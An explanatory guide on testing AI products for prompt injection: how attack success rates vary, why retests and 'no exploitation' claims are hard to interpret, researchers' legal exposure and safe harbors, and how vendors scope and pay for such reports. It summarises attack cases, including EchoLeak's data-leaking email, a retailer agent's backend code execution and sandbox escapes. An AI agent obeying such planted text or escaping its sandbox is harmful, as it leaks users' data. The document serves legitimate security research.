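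The same model can get different scores on benchmarks with the same name. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. By then the benchmark had new scenarios and attacks, and the test included automatic switches to older models. A researcher should therefore state the number of cases, the attempts allowed in each, and whether the attack text changed between attempts.

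A report of zero successful attacks needs the same details. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. If the scenarios were a random sample of what future attackers will try, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, but they were not. Willison (2026) similarly wrote that 6,000 failed attempts against an AI assistant offer no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

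### What can change between two tests

A vendor may change the service without notice, and may also release a new version to some accounts before others, so that two researchers testing on the same day use different versions. If an attack works on one account and fails on another, the cause may also be a difference in subscription level, region, connected tools or stored memories.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on a model's settings as on the choice of model. In a Cisco study of adversarial conversations, attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 43.5% of the time with its reasoning mode on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The rate also depends on how the model connects to the outside world. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in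 a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Sometimes a product answers with a different model from the one the tester selected. In the coding test that gave Fable 5.1 a 9.26% attack success rate, a safety classifier sent 95% of the validly answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An outsider who did not know about the switch would have attributed the older model's weakness to Fable 5.1.

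Professional testers also make mistakes about settings. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had used thinking. The default in Anthropic's API had changed, and the test software had not set the option explicitly.

Researchers can reduce these problems by alternating attack runs with control runs in the same hour and on the same account. If the results of both change at once, the product has probably changed in some general way. If only the attack stops working, a fix or a new filter is more likely. Small differences between dates may still be due to chance. *Divide and Inject* (2026) reports that repeating two adaptive searches three times each on identical tasks gave success rates with standard deviations of 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

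### Failed reproductions and failed retests

When a vendor replies "could not reproduce," its engineers may have tried the attack once or a hundred times. The report may be false, but it is also possible that the attack rarely works, that the vendor tested it on the wrong type of account, or that an update removed the flaw between report and review. GitHub failed to reproduce one reported injection, and even a large vendor's failure to do so does not prove that a report is false.

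When a vendor cannot reproduce an attack, the reported success rate helps to explain why. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of five-run tests, so that result is unremarkable. An attack that works 60% of the time will do so in only 1% of them, so the vendor and the researcher are probably testing different things. They can then compare dates, account types and settings, which is much easier if the vendor states how many runs it made and on which version.

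A retest is harder to interpret after the vendor announces a fix. The vendor may have only trained a filter on the exact wording in the researcher's report, which would block that wording but leave the rest of the product unchanged. The reported attack would then fail repeatedly, as it would if the vendor had repaired the design, so an outside researcher couldn't tell from those failures which change the vendor had made.

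Research on defences suggests that narrow fixes are common. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. When the researchers tried unfamiliar attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the model trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19 and the other on as many as 11. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since many of the attacks reworded the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

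A defence can lower an attack's success rate and still leave most vulnerabilities in place. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison of three defences in which the one that reduced the success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked. The paper also cites a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attacker, given 150 attempts, broke 40% of scenarios. An attacker restricted to a single technique broke 64%, so a broad search can miss a weakness that a narrower one finds.

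For this reason, a useful retest includes new wordings and other entry points for the hostile text, if the vendor's rules still permit testing. Fixing one entry point can weaken another. Damianakis and Psounis recount that when Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results, those versions became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted.

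The researcher can also test the boundary directly, without any injection. If the reported attack leaked data by making the product load an outside address, the researcher can openly ask the product to load an address on their own server. If the request still reaches the server, the channel remains open, and the vendor has probably changed only how the model or its filters treat hostile text. If no request arrives, the vendor may have closed the channel itself, though a filter could also have blocked the request.

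In a retest, a single verified leak proves that the fix is incomplete, but thirty failed attempts don't prove that it works. The tested wordings could still succeed nearly 10% of the time, and the failures provide little information about wordings nobody tried.

### What the vendor can see and the researcher cannot

Damianakis and Psounis designed their attacker to work with only an outsider's access. It has the user's request, the tool calls, their results and the visible replies, but not the system prompt, the model's internal activity or its hidden reasoning. It also has no information about which defences are active. Researchers testing a commercial product may have even less, because many products show only some of the tool calls.

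The vendor usually has logs showing which model answered, which filters ran and which machine made each request. It knows the architecture, so it can tell whether a strange reply came from a real file or was hallucinated. It may also be able to search other tenants' activity for the same attack, which a researcher has neither the means nor the permission to do.

An outsider can try to infer a product's architecture by repeating the attack in other products, but the results are hard to interpret. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones. Success in two products may therefore reflect a general weakness in how models follow instructions rather than a shared faulty component.

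A vendor can sometimes use its records to show that a researcher was wrong. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the outputs had not come from that model, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The company was well placed to check both claims, but readers without access to its logs could not verify them.

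The value of a statement that there is "no evidence of exploitation" depends on how likely the search was to find an attack if one had happened. Suppose, to take invented figures, that there was a 20% chance before the search that someone had exploited a flaw. If the search would detect exploitation nine times in ten, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 2%. If it would detect exploitation only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%, though the statement would be true in either case.

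Prompt injection is hard to find in logs because the product often behaves normally during an attack. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot retrieved an email, answered a question and included a web address in its reply. A search for the researcher's exact wording would miss a malicious email worded differently. The vendor may also have deleted older logs, or never recorded the outbound request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. When a vendor reports no exploitation, customers know only that it looked in some way and found nothing, unless it also gives the period it searched, the logs it kept for that period, and whether it looked for the effect of the attack or only for the reported text.

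## Permission to test and legal protection for researchers

The strongest way to prove that a boundary has failed is to cross it. With shipped software, researchers can do this on their own computers without putting anyone else at risk. A hosted service also holds other customers' data, so crossing a boundary there may violate the terms of service, a computer-misuse law or another customer's privacy. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their testing rules. The promise covers only some tests and binds only the vendor that makes it.

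### Tests that need only the researcher's accounts

A researcher needs only one account to test whether planted text can make a product send an invented secret to the researcher's own server. The researcher can also run code in the product's sandbox that tries to contact the same server, to test whether the sandbox has an outbound channel. These tests don't touch anyone else's data, but the product's terms may still forbid them.

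Microsoft's Security Testing Rules of Engagement encourage researchers to create test accounts or trial tenants for tests that need a second account to act as the victim. For Copilot, Microsoft also asks them to include the string "MSOBB" in the account or tenant name where possible, which marks the account as used for security research.

Researchers can use two accounts of their own to demonstrate a flaw that meets even Microsoft's highest severity rating. As of November 2024, Microsoft's AI severity classification rated an injection critical if the attacker could steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without that user doing anything. The testing rules forbid access to a real customer's data without permission, but the researcher can act as the other user in a demonstration.

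Testing this way between two tenants of a workplace product may mean paying for two subscriptions, and the vendor's abuse detection may shut down either account. In the February 2025 version of its general bounty rules, Google recommends using an account only for testing because it cannot guarantee that it will restore an account it has disabled.

### What the accounts cannot show

A second account helps only if the researcher can choose whose data the test exposes. If a flaw makes a product return random fragments of other customers' conversations, the first successful test exposes a stranger's conversation, because the researcher can't direct the attack at a test account.

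In the November 2025 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI tells researchers who come across other people's data to stop testing, report immediately and delete all copies. Microsoft gives similar instructions and asks researchers to acknowledge the access in their report. Deletion destroys the most direct evidence, but the researcher can still record the time, the request and the kind of data that appeared, so that the vendor can look for the event in its own logs.

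OpenAI does not count code running in its sandboxed Python interpreter as a flaw, because running code there is an intended feature. Researchers who think their code ran outside the sandbox must include in their report the output of a standard command that identifies the operating system. OpenAI publishes an example of what the command returns inside the sandbox, so researchers can use one line of harmless output to show that their code probably ran outside it.

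That line does not show what the researcher reached. The code may have run on a machine that many customers share, or in another disposable layer with nothing of value in it. To find out, the researcher would have to list files or explore the network, and Microsoft bans both. It encourages attempts to break out of shared containers, but requires "immediate cessation upon success". It also forbids researchers to collect secrets, run more code or move to other systems after a compromise.

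The researcher can prove the sandbox escape, but the vendor has to determine how much damage it could have caused. If the vendor says no customer data was within reach, the researcher has no permitted way to check. The researcher's report should describe the escape and ask what the environment could access, without guessing.

Google's general rules show how this affects payment. Google tells researchers to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it, without snooping around to demonstrate its severity, and says its panel will consider the maximum impact. But in the section on report quality, Google says it judges "the actual reported impact of the vulnerability", as opposed to its potential impact. A researcher who stops early could therefore be paid less if the panel follows the second passage.

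### What gives permission

Anyone who opens an account accepts the vendor's terms of service, which commonly forbid users from bypassing restrictions or interfering with the service. A researcher who breaches the terms may lose the account, and the vendor could sue for breach of contract even if the researcher committed no crime.

A bounty's rules can grant a limited exception. OpenAI tells researchers they are "authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy" and that the policy prevails over any conflicting agreement. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (last updated 20 November 2026) waive conflicting site policies, but only for research that complies with the bounty programme. Anthropic's rules contain no such waiver. Researchers have asked Google how its prohibited-use policy for generative AI relates to its bounty rules. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties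 at Alphabet* calls the two "complementary", so researchers need to read both.

In its safe-harbor clause, Microsoft promises not to take legal action or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It also declares that research consistent with its policy is "authorized" under US computer-misuse and copyright law. This declaration may protect researchers more than the promise does, because computer-misuse laws punish unauthorized access. A company that has authorized a test in writing will find it hard to persuade a court that the tester had no permission.

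The clause is much weaker as a basis for a lawsuit. Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and it counts asking beforehand in the researcher's favour. It can change the terms at any time. It also limits the damages a participant can recover to $100, even if Microsoft breaches the terms.

In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. It does not describe the research as authorized under any particular law. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws researchers have already disclosed, so someone who has finished testing but not yet reported has less certainty.

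A private contract can give testers the fullest permission. It can specify which machines they may attack, on what dates, and what they may read if they get in, so it is well suited to testing a vendor's host. But the vendor chooses who gets a contract, and the contract may restrict what testers can publish. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers, whom the company vets, selects and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also invites researchers to apply for private bounty campaigns on specific harms, such as biological risks.

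The table compares the vendors' public rules.

| Vendor | Other people's data | How far a proof may go | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Report accidental access and keep nothing | What is "minimally required" to prove the flaw | No legal action if Anthropic finds good faith |
| Google, general rules, February 2025 | Never attempt to access it | Report as soon as a potential flaw appears | No safe-harbor clause in these rules |
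| Microsoft | Stop, notify Microsoft and delete it | Initial proof of concept | Research "authorized"; no action over good-faith violations |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Stop, report and delete it | For a sandbox escape, the output of one identifying command | Safe harbor for research that follows the rules |

### Where the rules leave prompt injection

Many policies exclude certain types of flaw without making clear whether the vendor forbids testing for them or just won't pay for reports of them. This matters because a safe harbor normally protects only research that follows the policy.

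OpenAI is fairly clear about what research it permits and protects. It excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty but promises safe harbor for research on model issues that follows its policy. Its March 2026 safety programme expressly accepts prompt injections by third parties. An OpenAI help page refers researchers to the company's disclosure policy for instructions on requesting individual authorization to test, but the policy contains none and refers them to the bounty page.

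Anthropic's position is less clear. Its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", which in ordinary language would include most prompt-injection tests. The bounty rules of May 2026 omit that phrase but exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Neither document mentions prompt injection by name. A researcher who has made a product leak data can reasonably argue that the flaw lies in Anthropic's code or infrastructure, which the bounty covers. Asking before testing would still be safer, and both documents give an address for such questions.

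Microsoft is unusually permissive about testing the model itself. It encourages "attempting to break out of AI system boundaries", including by bypassing the system prompt, provided researchers work in their own tenant or have explicit authorization. The same rules prohibit using Microsoft's services for phishing or social engineering against others. A hostile email meant for an AI assistant can look much like phishing, so researchers should send it only to a test account.

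Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt an attack even if it is part of a valid test. Its permission does not cover certain subsidiaries. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has separate rules, although its safe harbor is almost word for word the same as Microsoft's.

### Connected tools and other companies' terms

Researchers need more than one permission to test an assistant connected to another company's email service or database. OpenAI accepts reports about risks from MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, but requires the testing to "comply with the terms of service of any third parties". Even if OpenAI permits an attack on ChatGPT, it cannot waive the terms of the company that provides the mailbox ChatGPT reads.

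Microsoft and GitHub warn researchers that a third party may sue or contact the police whatever the bounty's terms. If a report affects another company, Microsoft says it will share the contents only after notifying the researcher and obtaining that company's written commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission. If a third party sues anyway, Microsoft promises to make it known that the researcher complied with the policy, but it does not promise to pay for a defence.

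The number of permissions a researcher needs depends on who owns the assistant and the tools connected to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Gemini, Gmail, Drive and Calendar among the products in Google's AI bounty, so one company's programme covers both the assistant and the data it reads. When the owners differ, researchers can often avoid needing a second company's permission by building the connected tool themselves and running it on their own server. This tests whether the assistant obeys hostile text from a tool, but not whether a particular company's real connector has a flaw.

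### US computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue under the Act for certain kinds of harm, most commonly losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database for his work and his motive did not change that. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The Court left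 open whether only a technical barrier can put an area off limits, or whether a contract can too.

On this reading, a researcher who makes a product leak a made-up secret from their own account has a good argument that they stayed within their authorized access, even if they broke the terms of service. Running code that escapes the sandbox and reads files on the host is much harder to defend without permission, because the vendor had closed off the host.

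Prompt injection can also make it unclear whether access was authorized. An assistant may return a document that the researcher could not have opened directly, even though the researcher used only the chat window open to them and the vendor's own software fetched the document. A court could see this as permitted use of a badly designed product or as a trick to get past a barrier. The CFAA also punishes people who intentionally damage data by sending commands, so a researcher testing whether an agent can delete files should use files they own.

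In May 2022, the Justice Department reduced the risk of prosecution by directing federal prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which HackerOne repeats in its own guidance, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who keeps reading strangers' messages after proving a leak would struggle to meet the requirement to avoid harm.

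The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Research into data theft by prompt injection fits the definition fairly well because the theft exploits a security flaw, while research into biased or offensive answers fits less well.

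### The 2024 copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for research into generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because they came from companies' control over their platforms and not from Section 1201.

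That reasoning is partly reassuring because it suggests that much prompt testing does not circumvent an access control. But it does not protect against account closures or breach-of-contract claims, which were the researchers' main complaints.

A separate exemption for good-faith security research remained in force. It applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, and to other people's computers only if the owner or operator has authorized the work. A researcher studying a hosted service is nearly always working on someone else's computers, and so needs the vendor's authorization to use the exemption. Microsoft's clause is therefore useful in practice, because it both authorizes the research and waives DMCA claims over the measures protecting products within the bounty's scope. The next regular ruling is due in 2027.

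### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access one knows is unauthorised. As passed, the Act contained no defence for research in the public interest, so a British researcher depended on the vendor's permission and the prosecutor's discretion. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for security researchers, but until one is in force, unauthorised access remains unlawful even when the researcher means well.

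EU law leaves much of the legal protection for researchers to member states. A 2013 directive requires states to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems when it involves bypassing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each state to designate a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Its preamble encourages states to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers, but the directive itself does not give researchers immunity.

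Some states have gone further. Belgium has protected researchers since February 2023 if they meet conditions such as reporting promptly and doing no more than is necessary to prove the flaw. Portugal created an exemption in December 2025 for research in the interest of cybersecurity, with strict limits on methods and data handling. A researcher in one country may test a service run from another, so legal protection at home may not be enough. EU data-protection law can also apply to researchers who collect strangers' personal data.

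Vendors' policies offer little guidance on any of this. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that, among policies that required legal compliance but did not mention AI, three-quarters named no specific law. Microsoft's safe harbor names two federal statutes and a Washington State code, and covers "other applicable computer use laws" without listing any foreign ones.

### Proposals for a safe harbor for AI research

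In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbor to protect them from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from losing their accounts. They reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

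In a talk on the paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers outside elite institutions feared losing their accounts, and possibly their chances of working at the companies they tested. Longpre added that explicit permission came only through selective access programmes, which also skewed who did the research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research but had done nothing comparable for AI safety.

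A 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed legal safe harbors for researchers, along with rules of engagement, standard flaw reports and a system for sending reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI later put part of that plan into practice. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of AI vendors' policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the rest.

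In January 2026 the platform HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research, which its customers can adopt alongside its older one for conventional security research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized work.

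HackerOne also recommends protections that vendors' own clauses often lack. It says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that both sides should look to established practice if they disagree. Protection should not depend on accepting terms when submitting the report, because that leaves it unclear whether earlier testing is covered, and the company should not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne adds that clear authorization may also benefit companies by helping to distinguish a test from a data breach that privacy laws would require them to report.

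Companies can withdraw legal protections they have offered researchers. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, writes that the voting-app company Voatz removed its protections for independent researchers in 2020, after researchers at MIT found flaws in its software. Some of those involved said Voatz had also reported a researcher to the FBI. HackerOne then removed Voatz from its platform.

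HackerOne's AI safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it does not bring any new product into scope. Companies must opt in to it, whereas HackerOne enables the older safe harbor by default for new programmes. HackerOne's advice also does not bind its customers. Anthropic, for example, runs its bounty on HackerOne but reserves the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith.

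### Why vendors set limits

A vendor sees much the same traffic during an attack whether the attacker is a researcher or a thief. OpenAI says the purpose of its testing rules is to help it "distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". If a safe harbor covered anyone who claimed good intentions, a thief could get its protection by claiming them after being caught.

Several rules require researchers to identify themselves in advance. Anthropic requires bounty participants to create accounts with an email address supplied by HackerOne and to include their HackerOne username in their requests. This is a small burden for an honest researcher, but the vendor could use the same information to trace a criminal who complied.

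Other limits protect customers. Heavy automated traffic can slow a service, and a researcher exploring a host may find data belonging to customers who never agreed to a test. The vendor cannot easily consent for them, so even well-meaning researchers have good reason to stop at the first proof of a flaw.

The vendor's sole right to judge a researcher's good faith is harder to justify, because the report embarrasses the vendor and the researcher bears the legal risk if the vendor judges unfairly. Companies need to act quickly against an apparent attack, but they could still let a neutral person review the decision later.

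In 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows flaws. Microsoft condemned the releases and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against people who enabled criminals, which many researchers took as a threat. The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash* reports that Microsoft then said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people conducting or publishing security research. It reserved the right to work with law enforcement when someone breaks the law and harms customers.

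Microsoft's reassurance was a statement of intention posted on social media, which is weaker than a contractual safe harbor. The case did not involve AI, but Microsoft also runs Copilot's bounty. Simpson argues that talk of criminal enforcement makes researchers consider their own exposure before how to help with a fix. He cites a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The survey dates from 2016, so it is better evidence that the worry is long-standing than of how many researchers share it today.

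### Rein Security and the unnamed retailer

A published account can describe a test as careful without showing that anyone permitted it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports Rein Security's research on a major retailer's assistant. Rein wanted to show that filters on a model's inputs and outputs cannot protect an agent that also acts on other systems. It said outside content could influence the assistant and that its researchers eventually ran code in the agent's backend environment, all through the public mobile app.

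Rein found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and reported them to the retailer the next day. Rein published on 16 July, 125 days after the report, and said the retailer had still not fixed the flaws. It withheld the retailer's name "for legal reasons".

Rein's researchers also said they had not modified production systems, accessed user data beyond their own session or intentionally caused a denial of service. They ran the app in a controlled emulator, a simulated phone on a computer.

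These statements are useful, but they leave the most important boundary unclear. The emulator controlled only the researchers' side of the connection. According to Rein, the code ran in the agent's backend, which the researchers did not own. People can enter a system without modifying it, and computer-misuse laws apply to entry as well as damage. Requests from the app also passed through the retailer's systems to a large cloud provider's AI search service, so the retailer's consent might not have covered the whole test.

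Rein also found Google Maps keys in the app's traffic. SecurityInfoWatch does not report whether the researchers tried them. For comparison, Microsoft's rules prohibit using someone else's credentials, even if they have leaked publicly.

The article mentions no bounty programme, safe harbor, contract or consent from the retailer. It calls the research "independent" and says that Rein used responsible disclosure, but that describes how Rein reported the flaws, not whether it had permission to look for them. The legal reasons for withholding the retailer's name could include a confidentiality agreement, a threat from the retailer or caution by Rein's lawyers. Because the retailer is anonymous, readers cannot check whether its policy allowed the testing.

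The account does not show that Rein had permission, but it doesn't show that Rein acted unlawfully either, and a trade-press article may omit details that Rein recorded elsewhere. Rein could have stated, without naming the retailer, whether a policy or written agreement covered the test and whether it allowed code to run on the backend.

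## Which reports vendors accept and how they rate them

Even if a researcher has permission to test and follows every rule, the vendor may decide that the result is not a vulnerability. The vendor first decides whether the flaw is within its policy's scope, then usually rates its severity, which affects how much it pays. Vendors agree that a flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data is a security flaw, but they disagree about whether prompt injection itself is one, so a report's wording can affect the decision.

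### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh compared the reporting policies of 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the companies from nine lists of AI products kept by the market analyst Gartner, which cover model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms, among others. They looked for each company's policy on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, in the standard files where websites publish security contacts, and on the open web.

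No reporting channel was found at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Data-science and machine-learning platforms were the most likely to have no channel, at 68%, compared with 8% of model providers.

The researchers divided the 168 policies they found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split what these companies wrote about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then coded the rest.

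The table shows how often policies that named a type of flaw accepted or excluded it.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
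| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages here come from the paper's counts because its text gives slightly different figures in places for the harmful-output and hallucination rows. The 71% for prompt injection is a share of only 14 mentions, so one company changing its position would move it by about seven points. At most ten of the 264 companies named prompt injection as a flaw they accept, and most of the others with a policy did not mention it.

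Policies were more likely to put a flaw in scope when they described it by its effect. Of the mentions of a broken security goal, such as one customer reaching another's data, 29 of 32 were in scope, compared with 25 of 50 mentions of what a generative model produces, such as offensive or false text. As one explanation, Piao, Li and Woods suggest that a vendor wants to fix a leak of user data whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection.

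Policies that mentioned AI offered safe harbor far more often than the rest and were also more thorough in other ways. Of these policies, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others, and 79% listed ineligible flaws, compared with 41%. Companies with experienced security teams probably write fuller policies and also think of AI, so adding a sentence about AI to a thin policy would not add the other protections.

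Only 33 bug bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The researchers also used archived pages to trace 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor added an exclusion, and at least 20 companies made changes in 2024 alone. The paper dates the first acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, in the software company Asana's policy. That is about two years before the term came into general use, so the date may be wrong.

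The researchers then compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and newspapers are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive answer than an unnoticed data theft. The gap therefore does not show that vendors have the wrong priorities.

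A study of policies cannot show how companies treat the reports they receive. The policy for the code editor Cursor did not mention AI, yet its developer fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 companies used bounty platforms whose forms offer AI categories, but the companies' policies did not say whether they accept reports of AI flaws. The study also could not examine ten private bounties because only invited researchers can see them.

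Google says it received more than 140 reports in the first year after it began paying for reports of generative-AI flaws. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across its whole reward programme. These figures date from 2024 and cover every kind of generative-AI flaw, so they do not show how often Google accepts prompt-injection reports.

### Microsoft rates the effect

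When Microsoft introduced its severity ratings for AI flaws in 2023, it wrote in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* that the ability to inject part of a prompt is not itself a vulnerability. It becomes one if the injected text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a different task.

The June 2026 version of Microsoft's severity table still rates data theft and privileged actions as critical if they require nothing from the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops one level, to important. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

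In Microsoft's December 2024 reward table, a high-quality report of this kind of flaw earned $30,000 if the flaw was critical and $12,000 if it was important. A low-quality report of a critical flaw also earned $12,000. Moderate flaws earned nothing until February 2025, when Microsoft began paying up to $5,000 for them, according to SecurityWeek.

Microsoft does not normally pay for leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. It may also refuse to pay for types of flaws for which it is already "actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft doesn't identify those types in the bounty's list of exclusions, so a researcher may spend weeks documenting a flaw that the company is already trying to fix more broadly.

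### Google accepts the theft but not the injection alone

Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, and press accounts disagreed about whether it covered prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed prompt injections among the flaws covered.

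Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo gave a clearer account at the DEF CON security conference in 2026. They wrote in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* that the programme covers data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection. A rogue action changes the victim's account or data in a way that clearly affects security. Google therefore pays for reports of injections that harm someone else, but treats an injection that only changes the model's words as a content problem, which users can report through the product.

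Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the flaw. It pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in its flagship products and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product such as its coding agent Jules. For data theft, it pays up to $15,000 in either group. Bonuses for novelty and a good report can raise the highest reward to $30,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine, interaction with the AI system must be an integral part of the flaw, so an ordinary bug in a page that contains a chatbot belongs in another programme.

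On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, most of them invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). The pause does not apply to its AI bounty.

### OpenAI sets a success rate

OpenAI's main bounty pays for conventional security flaws. Its Safety Bug Bounty, added in March 2026, also covers harmful behaviour that might not meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. OpenAI applies its 50% reproducibility threshold to one part of this programme, attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent.

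OpenAI's abuse and safety bug bounty covers its agents, its Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. Rewards reach $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. This is a quarter of Microsoft's top payment, although OpenAI can move a report to its security bounty if it fits better there.

The report must also propose clear steps to reduce the risk. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that it wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A recommendation to make the model more resistant to prompt injection would probably fail this test. A proposal to stop a particular tool from contacting unknown addresses is much more specific.

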